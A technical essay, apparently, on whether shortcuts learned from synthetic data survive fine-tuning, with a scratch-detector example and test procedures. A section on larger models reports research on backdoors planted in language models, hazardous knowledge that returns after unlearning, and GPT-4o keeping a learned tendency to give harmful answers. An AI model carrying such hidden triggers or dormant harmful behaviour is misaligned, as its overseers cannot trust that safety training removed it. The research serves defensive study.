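Linear models usually include a bias, a constant added to every score. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues treat the bias as the weight on an input that is always 1. A cue *c* that equals 1 in every real example is another such input, so its weight *w*₂ and the bias *b* receive the same gradient. Suppose *b* starts at 0 and *w*₂ at 0.8, with equally many examples of each label. The gradient is *w*₂ + *b*, so both fall by equal amounts until their sum is zero, at *w*₂ = 0.4 and *b* = −0.4. The model now makes no errors on the real data but still has half its original weight on the cue. If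 a later photograph has *c* = −1, its score shifts by −0.8.

A large network has many features that hardly vary across a narrow set of photographs, and fine-tuning spreads the correction across them. If ten inputs were constant, including the cue and the bias, the cue weight would fall only from 0.8 to 0.72.

### What weight decay changes

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) analysed its effect on a linear network. The part of the weights that the training inputs cannot affect stays constant without decay, but falls towards zero as exp(−*λt*) with decay of strength *λ*. In the long run, even very weak decay selects the smallest weights that fit the data. Weight decay would therefore eventually remove the leftover cue weight in the worked example,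 whether the cue is absent or constant.

Weight decay alone can take a very long time to remove a shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, a weight that only decay acts on takes about 14,000 steps to halve. Examples that contradict the shortcut halve it in seven steps at the same learning rate. Decay also shrinks useful weights that the real examples happen not to use, and it does so as fast as it shrinks a shortcut.

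### Beyond one layer

In a deep network, the features can change during fine-tuning, so the linear argument no longer holds exactly. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies one of the simplest two-layer models, in which each feature's weight is the product of two trainable numbers. In the paper's target data, all features vary independently at random, so an irrelevant feature learned in pretraining is uncorrelated with the label there.

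With noise-free labels and enough examples, fine-tuning removes the irrelevant features completely. The sufficient number of examples grows in proportion to

*s* + *f*₀ + *m* log *d*,

apart from a term for the desired confidence. Here *s* is the number of core features, *f*₀ the number of inherited irrelevant ones, *m* the number of core features that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and *d* the number of all features. Each inherited false feature therefore adds much less to the requirement than a missing core feature does. With a million features, log *d* is about 14.

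With noisy labels, training has to stop early or the model fits the noise. The model is then guaranteed not to pick up new irrelevant features, but it may keep those inherited from pretraining, and more data does not in general ensure that they disappear. Starting from pretrained weights has an effect similar to a penalty that is zero for an inherited weight as long as the weight keeps its sign. The remaining weights on irrelevant features may still be small, since the bound on the total error in the weights halves each time the amount of data quadruples.

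### Planted squares, dogs and faces

Salman and colleagues also tested deep image networks. They pretrained on photographs, which stand in for synthetic data here because some contained a cue that did not predict the label in the later task. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the result and fine-tuned it on other image collections without squares. They then added the square to test pictures the model had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong. Because a square can cause errors simply by covering part of a picture, they compared these models with ones pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

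After last-layer retraining, the models that had seen the square in pretraining were more sensitive to it on every target collection. After full fine-tuning, the effect was weaker but still present. Putting the square on a small share of the source pictures was enough to produce the effect, and a larger share did not make it consistently stronger after fine-tuning. Other architectures, tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, were also still affected by the cue after last-layer retraining. After full fine-tuning, all of them were less affected by it than ResNet-18 was.

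The researchers next placed the square at random across the classes of the target data, so some examples contradicted the shortcut. Full fine-tuning then removed the model's sensitivity to the square, while last-layer retraining only reduced it.

Frozen features that mix the cue with useful information would explain the difference. Suppose the frozen layers provide a single feature equal to *y* + *c*. If the cue is random, the best last-layer weight on this feature is 0.5, which gives the cue as much influence as the core feature, so a misleading cue reduces the margin to zero. Only a change in the lower layers can separate the cue from the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues corrected shortcuts by retraining the last layer, which should be possible when the frozen layers also represent the core feature separately.

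Salman and colleagues then tested a naturally occurring cue by training a model to distinguish dogs from cats on photographs in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They fine-tuned it on photographs of 485 dogs and 485 cats without people, and it remained highly sensitive to people whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole model. The linear argument predicts this result because photographs without people are uninformative about this cue. Weight decay could hardly have helped, because at their settings about 100 training steps would shrink a weight that received no other updates by less than 0.1%.

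In the last of these experiments, they trained models to classify celebrity faces as young or old. The biased source data contained 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women. A comparison model trained on 2,500 faces from each group. They fine-tuned both models on 10,000 new faces, half young and half old, in three versions: only women, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. (According to the main text, the mixed set in its figure has equal numbers, but according to the appendix it is the 80% set.) In all three versions, and under both kinds of fine-tuning, the model from the biased source remained more sensitive to gender than the comparison model.

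The cue is constant in the women-only set, so the linear argument explains why that set fails to correct the shortcut. The result for the equal set is more surprising. Full fine-tuning did not remove the whole effect, even though half of the faces contradict the rule that men are old and women young. It had removed the whole effect of the yellow square.

Shortcuts that nobody planted also survived fine-tuning. ImageNet models associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls and mesh patterns with chain-link fences, neither of which is a CIFAR-10 class. When the researchers overlaid these patterns on CIFAR-10 images, the predictions of ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 became heavily skewed, while models trained only on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

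### Small changes to the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pretrained one network to classify celebrity faces by gender, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 1,024 faces to recognise one of eleven other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of faces without the attribute that a model labels as having it.

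The gender network ended up no more biased than the most biased control for seven of the eleven attributes, but more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. Inherited bias was stronger when the attribute correlated more with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute.

The amount of data also mattered. The gender and control networks became equally biased at about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags, which are harder to learn and correlate more with gender. But more data does not always help. In a companion test on everyday scenes chosen so that the objects correlated strongly with gender, the gap between the two kinds of network grew when the fine-tuning set increased from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the correlation was useful enough in these scenes for the networks to benefit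 from continuing to learn it.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The researchers raised this share in the fine-tuning set, by selecting different faces or giving some of the existing ones more weight, and left it at 20% in the test set. The table shows the results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random face with eyebags higher than a random face without them.

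| Women among fine-tuning faces with eyebags | AUC, different faces | Bias, different faces | AUC, reweighted faces | Bias, reweighted faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

The pattern was similar for recognising chairs in everyday scenes. Raising the share of women from 20% to 40% reduced bias from 2.4 points to 0.2 in a network pretrained on pictures of places, without changing its AUC. Reducing the bias took larger changes to the data when only 128 faces were used for fine-tuning.

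Part of the small loss in AUC may be unavoidable, because gender still predicts eyebags in the test set and a model that ignores it loses useful information. The same correction should not cause this loss for a cue that doesn't predict the label in deployment.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied gaps in coverage by fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise household objects from around the world. They used 128 pictures, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection. The network recognised 8.4% of the objects in that collection, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on more diverse pictures. When 20% of the fine-tuning pictures came from the diverse collection, the ImageNet network recognised 21.7%.

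### How far the two studies agree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their conclusion and that of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. This explanation fits the randomised square, which only full fine-tuning could correct, but not the dogs or the faces, where the shortcut also survived full fine-tuning.

The kind of real data accounts for more of the difference between the two studies. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on both men and women, with and without the attribute, so their data included examples that contradicted the shortcut, except at the extreme settings. Raising the share of women from 20% to 40% added more such examples. In most of Salman and colleagues' experiments, the cue was either absent from the fine-tuning data or constant across it. Both studies found that a shortcut can survive ordinary fine-tuning, and that contradicting examples weaken it when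 all the weights can change.

The two studies still disagree about faces with equal numbers of men and women. One likely reason is the choice of task. Wang and Russakovsky excluded age from their attributes because it looks different in men and women. If a network has learned signs of age that are mixed up with gender, it has no core feature independent of gender and must learn one during fine-tuning. The studies also used different networks, and Wang and Russakovsky searched for good learning rates and decay settings, while Salman and colleagues report one setting for the faces. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences.

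### Language and vision-language models

Recent tests on larger models mostly fit this account, though few of them control how a cue appears in the fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases in language models, such as changing an answer when a question mentions an irrelevant number. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's. The resulting patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, with scores of 0.104 and 0.028 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect.

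Neither set of instructions was chosen to contradict the biases, so the data was largely uninformative and the biases would be expected to persist. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what contradicting instructions could achieve. The low scores also show that the grouping was loose, and fine-tuning did change individual biases. For example, OLMo's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable went from almost absent to clear.

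Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it should be even less likely to remove a learned bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured gender bias in language models on a task that requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, and found correlations of at least 0.94 between the bias before and after the models were adapted with prompts.

Real fine-tuning data can contain shortcuts, and examples that support a shortcut can create it as well as preserve it. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, O'Riordan (2026) fine-tuned a language model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, and the model's answers on unrelated topics also shifted politically. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a false correlation in fine-tuning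 data between 10% and 90%, on tasks including mathematics and document question answering. Performance often fell at 90%.

The most direct comparison between contradicting and ordinary examples comes from vision-language models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 photographs with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue. One shows a person walking with ski poles, which suggest skiing. For each photograph, they generated ten more images with the same question, correct answer and cue. They fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on photographs with other cues.

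| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on unseen misleading cues (Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42%, 35% | 73%, 81% |
| Ordinary questions | 49%, 34% | 71%, 80% |
| Contradicting photographs | 59%, 46% | 66%, 81% |
| Contradicting generated images | 80%, 78% | 57%, 67% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71%, 65% | 65%, 74% |

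Ordinary questions helped one model a little and the other not at all. Contradicting examples helped both, even with cues absent from the fine-tuning data. The generated images may have worked better than the photographs only because there were ten times as many. Each test used only about 25 photographs, but the differences were large enough to notice even in samples that small.

The gain came with a loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. Another explanation is that the fine-tuning data contained a new shortcut. In every generated image, the prominent cue suggested a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting the obvious answer. This rule would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data recovered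 about half of the loss, which is consistent with this explanation.

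## Whether the shortcut is gone or only unused

A model that does well on real photographs after fine-tuning may still contain the shortcut it learned from renderings. The shortcut is *erased* if its cue no longer affects the model's answers and the weights retain nothing of the shortcut. It is *overridden* if it still operates but something else in the network outweighs or cancels it. It is *untriggered* if it would still decide the answer when the cue is present, but the test photographs do not contain the cue.

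The two-weight model from the previous section can end up in each of these states. Training on real data without the cue leaves the shortcut untriggered after ten steps and overridden after long training. Long training on data with a random cue erases the shortcut. The table shows the margin for each pair of weights; a positive margin means the answer is right.

| State of the shortcut (core weight, cue weight) | No cue | Misleading cue | Misleading cue, core feature at half strength |
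|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered (0.72, 0.80) | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.44 |
| Overridden (1.0, 0.80) | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Erased (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All of these models answer correctly on a real test set without the cue, so that test cannot tell them apart. Adding a misleading cue exposes a shortcut that the original test set didn't trigger. To expose a shortcut that the core feature overrides, testers must also weaken that feature, for example by making a scratch fainter.

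Even that fails if the network cancels the shortcut instead of outweighing it. One part of the network may still compute "a rim means a scratch" while a later part subtracts the result. If the subtraction is exact, the network gives the same answer on every input as a network without the rule. To tell the two apart, a tester has to disable the part that does the cancelling, or retrain both networks briefly and see whether the shortcut comes back sooner in one of them. This matters if the factory plans to update its detector later, because further training could undo the cancellation.

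### Mechanisms as invariances

Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanism by the changes to the input that leave its performance alone. They treat each picture as the product of independent settings *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, one of which might fix the shape of the object and another the position of a box. An intervention resets one of these and keeps the rest. A model is *invariant* to interventions on *z*ᵢ if

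loss on the original data = average loss when *z*ᵢ takes random values.

Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A model invariant to each of two interventions is also invariant to both together, so a tester can try them one at a time.

This definition uses the loss, so it is stricter than one that only counts right answers. In the table above, a misleading cue leaves the overridden model's answer correct but cuts its margin from 1.0 to 0.2, which raises the loss. The definition still does not detect a perfectly cancelled shortcut, because it covers only what the network outputs.

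The next step is to compare models by their weights. For two sets of weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, the straight line between them is

*θ*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*θ*₁ + *tθ*₂, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

Each point on the line is a network whose weights are a weighted average of the two networks' weights. The line has a *loss barrier* if the loss at some point exceeds the same weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function, so Lubana and colleagues also match the units of the two networks before drawing the line.

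They conjecture that two models with low loss on a dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if a loss barrier remains on the straight line between them after this matching. They prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. The line has to be straight because they could also join dissimilar models by simple curved paths along which the loss stayed low.

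The conjecture doesn't work in reverse, because two models with no barrier between them can still use different mechanisms. On the synthetic data of the worked example, where the cue always equals the label, the weights (0.2, 0.8) and (1.0, 0) both give zero loss. So does every blend of them, since the two weights always sum to 1. But the first model relies mostly on the cue and the second ignores it. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, similarly find that models in the same low-loss region can differ substantially on measures of privacy. A barrier between the model before and after fine-tuning is therefore a sign that its mechanism changed, but the absence of one doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same.

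### Reading the four test sets

Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, 60% of which had a small box whose position indicated the class. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without boxes, as a stand-in for real data.

The four test sets described earlier can show which property the model uses. A model that ignores the box should do about equally well without the box, with it, and with it in a random position. In the remaining set, the box stays but a random photograph replaces the original, and the correct answer is the class the box indicates. A model that ignores the box should score about 10% on this set, because a random photograph belongs to that class one time in ten. A model that uses only the box should score near 100% on this set and near 10% when the position is random.

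| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in place | Box at random | Photograph replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Full, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then all weights | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

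Ordinary full fine-tuning scores 75.7% or 75.8% on photographs without boxes, so a developer who tested only on those would prefer it. But the model still has the shortcut, which photographs without boxes don't trigger. With the box in a random position, accuracy falls to 23.6% at the medium rate, and when the photograph and the box disagree, the model's prediction usually matches the box.

This result is expected for uninformative examples, and it does not show that fine-tuning fails on examples that contradict the shortcut. The comparison also puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage, because Kirichenko and colleagues designed it for examples where the cue is present but not linked to the label.

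Ordinary fine-tuning did change the mechanism in two cases. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the old and new weights, and the fine-tuned model became invariant to the box. However, a rate that large destroys much of what the model learned in the first stage. After fine-tuning on only 2,500 clean photographs, the model was often poor at recognising objects, and Lubana and colleagues omit those results from their comparison of methods.

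The mechanism also changed when every training photograph had a box that indicated its class, even at a small learning rate. That model had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so fine-tuning had to create useful features from scratch. A milder version of this may explain why the model fine-tuned at the medium rate relied on the box less often when 90% of the training photographs had one than when 60% did. With boxes on 90% of the photographs, the model followed the box in 46.6% of cases with a replaced photograph after fine-tuning at the medium rate, but still did so in 90.7% at the small rate.

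### Pushing the weights across a barrier

If a barrier implies a different mechanism, then moving the weights to the far side of one should change the mechanism. *Connectivity-based fine-tuning* does this by minimising

*L* = *L*_clean + *L*_barrier + *L*_invariance / *K*,

where *K* is the number of classes.

*L*_clean is the usual classification loss on the photographs without boxes. For *L*_barrier, the procedure picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the old ones, usually near the middle, and measures the loss there on photographs with boxes. *L*_barrier is the distance between this loss and 1, so minimising it pushes the loss towards 1 and creates a barrier of limited height. *L*_invariance is the squared distance, for each class, between the network's average next-to-last-layer activations on photographs with boxes and on photographs without them. The method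 therefore needs some of the original synthetic data as well as clean data, but it does not need the same photograph in both versions.

The barrier term pushes the model away from its old mechanism without specifying a new one. Lubana and colleagues show this on a dataset that joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing whose type indicates the class in 70% of the training images. With only the barrier term, the fine-tuned model scored 74.6% on photographs alone, but 28.2% with the matching clothing and 24.9% with random clothing. It had stopped using the clothing to choose a class, but any clothing disrupted its answers. With both the barrier and invariance terms, accuracy was 70.0% with matching clothing and 59.2% with random clothing.

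The invariance term was not enough by itself either. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the cue was the position and colour of the box. With the cue in 60% of training images, the full method scored 36.4% when the cue was random, compared with 17.5% without the barrier term. In the hardest setting, with the cue in 90% of the CIFAR-100 images, the full method still relied partly on the cue, and the model chose the class indicated by the box 46% of the time when the photograph was random.

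On CIFAR-10, the box seems to have stopped affecting the model's answers, rather than merely being outweighed by the photograph. The model misclassified about a quarter of photographs without boxes, presumably because their core features were weak or unclear. If the box still had some influence, placing it correctly should have corrected some of these answers, but accuracy was slightly lower with the correct box than with no box. Earlier layers could still compute the class from the box if a later correction cancelled the effect, because the invariance term only makes class averages match near the end of the network.

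### Old abilities under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of survival in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They built some models with Tracr, which translates a short program directly into transformer weights, so they knew exactly what these models computed. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

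In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues first trained a model to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. They call such a small addition to an old ability a *wrapper*. If *f* is the old ability and *g* is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)).

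They tested for the old ability in three ways:

1. They *pruned* the network, removing the neurons whose loss most improved its performance on the old task. At a small fine-tuning learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore counting of a, while performance on b fell. The wrapper therefore occupied a small part of the network.
2. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activations. When the fine-tuning data contained the false correlation, a probe could still recover the number of a's from a model that no longer reported it.
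3. They *retrained* the model on the old task. A model with little earlier practice on b, whose fine-tuning had favoured the wrapper, regained perfect accuracy on a in about 3,000 steps. A control model that had first learned to count b, and had no buried ability to count a, took 4,500 steps and managed it only at the higher learning rate.

The false correlation in this design is in the fine-tuning data, while a model learns a shortcut from synthetic data in the first stage of training. Counting *a* is also a legitimate ability that became part of a shortcut only when fine-tuning reused it. The experiment therefore applies to synthetic shortcuts only by analogy. It shows that fine-tuning can mask an old computation with a small correction, and the same could happen when the old computation is a shortcut.

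Another experiment by Jain and colleagues is closer to the case of removal. They trained language models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of the fine-tuned models put a twist in 12% of its stories, as did a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After both models trained on stories with twists for 30 steps, the fine-tuned model put a twist in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the shares were 75% and 81%, so the fine-tuned model's head start was visible only early on.

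### Evidence from larger models

Both studies used small networks and simple planted cues, and a network trained on millions of photographs might change differently. Later experiments on language models used larger networks, but most concern planted triggers, facts or skills rather than shortcuts learned from synthetic data.

The closest match to an untriggered shortcut is a *backdoor*, a rule that someone plants in a model so that a particular phrase triggers a particular behaviour. For example, three rare words in a row might make the model continue in French. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary text without the trigger words left the backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model intact. The researchers then put one trigger into 1% of the training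 texts and followed it with the normal continuation. This suppressed the backdoor after twenty training steps, which included about 200 such texts in total.

This repeats the contrast between uninformative and contradicting examples at a much larger scale. Training against one trigger often suppressed others too. Training the Llama model to ignore its German trigger also disabled the French one. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore that pattern in general. Bouger and colleagues measured the models' outputs and the shifts in their activations, but did not test whether retraining would quickly restore the backdoors, which may have been overridden rather than erased.

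In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o kept traces of a learned behaviour after further fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned it to write insecure code, which can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions. When the prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, which resembled the earlier training, 0.41% of its responses were harmful, about ten times the rate on standard questions. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. Models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave harmful answers 25% of the time with the same prompt.

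Brief retraining has shown that large models can keep abilities they no longer display. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied 9-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason from repeated worked solutions and then stopped doing so after later training. Forcing them to start reasoning was not enough to restore the ability, because they often gave up partway. Twenty updates of training on how to reason closed nearly the whole gap left by the later training, whether that training had used instructions or bare answers. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its accuracy on that knowledge. For two of these methods, brief retraining then raised accuracy by 27 and 30 percentage points.

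#### How long the remains last

An overridden rule can later disappear. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several ways of expressing each symbol, then continued training on text that used only half of those expressions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expressions but still interpreted them correctly in the input. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

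Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different causes. The training examples consistently push the model to stop using the missing expressions, so the weights move steadily, by a distance proportional to *ηt* after *t* steps at learning rate *η*. The examples don't push the model to stop understanding those expressions. That ability decays because random differences between batches move the weights in a random walk, which covers a distance proportional only to *η*√*t*. The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for suppression and 1/*η*² for the loss of understanding. Tripling the learning rate makes the first three times as fast and the second nine times as fast. Strong enough weight decay also speeds up the loss of understanding, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights can prevent it.

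They found the same order of events in a 34-million-parameter model that was trained on English and French, then on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French before step 100. When training on both languages resumed, a copy saved at step 100 recovered French almost at once, but copies from step 1,000 onwards took nearly as long as a model that had never seen French. In two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two speeds differed only in some cases.

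These results suggest that a long fine-tuning run could first override a shortcut and much later erase it. But random drift is indiscriminate, so it also degrades useful abilities that the new data do not use.

Methods designed for removal may work faster. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) took a language model that had unlearned facts on five topics and retrained it on two of them. After 1,000 steps, the model answered 9 of 60 questions on the other three topics, so retraining restored little beyond the facts it taught. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that planting a new, harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the existing ones across 115 experiments. This would count as erasure in the sense used here only if retraining restored the old backdoors no faster than it installs them in a fresh model.

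The evidence from larger models thus supports the view that a model can lose a behaviour without losing the mechanism that produces it. It does not show how often fine-tuning on real data erases a shortcut learned from synthetic data, because none of these experiments followed such a shortcut through both stages of training in a large model.

### A test procedure

To test whether its scratch detector has lost the bright-rim rule, the factory needs the fine-tuned detector, some real photographs, a small set of the original renderings and a control model. The control should have the same architecture and go through the same two stages of training, except that rims appear at random in its renderings. It then learns as much about scratches and renderings as the detector does, but rims never predict scratches in its training data.

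**Counterfactual tests.** The tester edits photographs, adding rims to undamaged parts and adding or removing rims on scratched parts, including faintly scratched ones. It helps to record the detector's scores as well as its answers, because a rim may shift a score without changing the answer. The tester also runs the control model on the same photographs to check whether the editing itself causes errors.

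If rims change the detector's answers much more than the control's, the detector still relies on rims. This doesn't prove that the reliance came from the renderings, because the detector may also have learned it from the real photographs. It also doesn't measure how often the detector will fail in the factory. If rims don't change the detector's answers, the shortcut isn't just inactive for lack of rims like these, but the network may still contain it and be cancelling its effect.

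To probe for the cue, the tester freezes the detector and trains a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict whether a picture contains a rim. Rims must be equally common on scratched and undamaged parts in these pictures, or the probe could succeed by detecting scratches.

A successful probe shows that the network still carries information about rims, but not that it uses this information to detect scratches. The control model may carry it too, since a network that recognises edges will respond to a bright outline. Pruning can provide stronger evidence. If disabling a few neurons makes rims affect the detector's answers again, but doing the same to the control does not, the detector was probably overriding the shortcut. If a linear probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

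**Brief re-exposure.** The tester trains the detector and the control on a small set of the original renderings, in which rims predict scratches, and repeats the counterfactual test every few steps. Both models will eventually learn the shortcut, so the tester compares how quickly they learn it. A network with random starting weights would be a poor control, because general knowledge also speeds up learning. In the bilingual experiment by Luo and colleagues, a model that knew only English learned French faster than an untrained one.

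If the shortcut returns sooner in the detector, its weights have kept something that makes the shortcut easier to relearn. This doesn't prove that the shortcut was affecting any answers before the retraining began, but it could come back if the factory later updates the detector on similar renderings.

The absence of a head start is weaker evidence, for several reasons:

- Shortcuts tend to use cues that networks learn easily. If the control picks up the rim rule within a few steps, there is little room for the detector to be faster. In the grammar experiment, models relearned the simplest rules more slowly than untrained models learned them, because they first had to undo the suppression.
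- The choice of training settings can hide a surviving ability. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining with plain gradient descent restored nothing in any of the language models it tested, while another common optimiser, AdamW, did restore unlearned content. The retraining data matter too. Some models seemed robust until the data included examples of what they had unlearned.
- A badly damaged network may fail to relearn anything, which *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* warns can look like successful removal.

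The tester can check for these problems by running the same re-exposure on an early copy of the detector, saved during fine-tuning, just after the rims stopped changing its answers. If the shortcut doesn't return quickly in that copy either, the settings are probably too insensitive to show whether the final detector has lost it.

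## Why accuracy on the synthetic data falls

A scratch detector often does worse on renderings after fine-tuning on photographs, for three main reasons. It may stop using a cue that predicted scratches in the renderings, which is the purpose of the fine-tuning. It may lose useful abilities through forgetting. It may also adjust to a different mix of labels, which makes it more or less likely to report a scratch but does not necessarily reduce its ability. Synthetic accuracy alone does not show which of these has happened.

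### What the cue was worth

The *unavoidable loss* from removing a shortcut is the best possible accuracy on the synthetic data using the cue minus the best possible without using it. Any further loss is *avoidable* in principle, though avoiding it may take more data or a better training method.

Suppose half of all images show a scratch, and the detector has two signals, a core feature and a cue, each pointing to "scratch" or "no scratch". The core feature is right 80% of the time on both renderings and photographs. The cue is right 95% of the time on renderings and 50% on photographs. For a given label, the errors of the two signals are independent.

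The choice of rule matters only when the core feature and the cue disagree. Only the core feature is right on 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of renderings, and only the cue is right on 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. The most accurate rule for renderings is therefore to always follow the cue.

| Rule | Synthetic accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 95% | 50% |
| Ignore the cue | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the cue on renderings and the core feature on photographs | 95% | 80% |

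If fine-tuning makes the detector ignore the cue, its accuracy on the synthetic data will unavoidably fall by 15 points, from 95% to 80%. If it falls to 72%, the other 8 points of the drop were avoidable.

If the cue is right on only 75% of renderings, the core feature is right and the cue wrong on 20% of them, and the reverse is true on 15%. The best rule therefore follows the core feature and scores 80% with or without the cue, so removing the shortcut need not lower synthetic accuracy. Accuracy could even rise, because networks sometimes rely on an easily detected cue that is less reliable than the core feature. A detector that had followed this cue would go from 75% to 80% by switching to the core feature.

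A weak cue can still improve accuracy if the core feature is more reliable in some images than in others. For example, the core feature might be right on 95% of sharp images and 65% of blurred ones, with equal numbers of each. If the cue is right 75% of the time, the best rule uses the core feature on sharp images and the cue on blurred ones. This rule scores 85% overall, compared with 80% for the core feature alone.

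### Keeping the shortcut for synthetic inputs

The last rule in the table does not lower accuracy on the synthetic data. A model that can tell renderings from photographs can keep using the cue on renderings, where it works, and use the core feature on photographs. Photographs that contradict the cue do not rule this out, because they show only that the cue fails in photographs. Networks can often recognise the source. In the experiment by Odunlami and colleagues, a network told generated pictures from real ones almost perfectly. Some robot controllers trained on both simulated and real data also behave differently in simulation than in the real world.

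Such a model still has the shortcut, and its accuracy on real data depends on recognising the source of each image. If it treats one photograph in ten as a rendering, that accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Synthetic accuracy that stays at 95% is therefore a warning sign when the core feature alone gives only 80%.

### A different mix of labels

Suppose the detector uses only the core feature, and 10% of the photographs show a scratch instead of half. When the core feature indicates a scratch, the probability of one is now

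0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%.

The most accurate answer is therefore always "no scratch". This is right for 90% of the photographs but only 50% of the renderings, so synthetic accuracy has dropped by 30 points. The detector's score separates scratched from undamaged parts as well as it did before. Adding ln 9 (about 2.2) to the log-odds of a scratch brings synthetic accuracy back to 80%.

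To check whether the mix of labels caused the drop, a developer can choose a new decision threshold on a few renderings and see whether most of the lost accuracy returns.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used changes in the original score to diagnose why a model fails on a new dataset. They trained a model on an original dataset, fine-tuned it on a small number of examples from a "challenge" dataset on which it did badly, and tested it on both. They distinguished three outcomes:

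1. The model does well on the challenge data and keeps its original score. The original training data probably lacked variety.
2. Neither score changes much. The model itself probably cannot handle the challenge.
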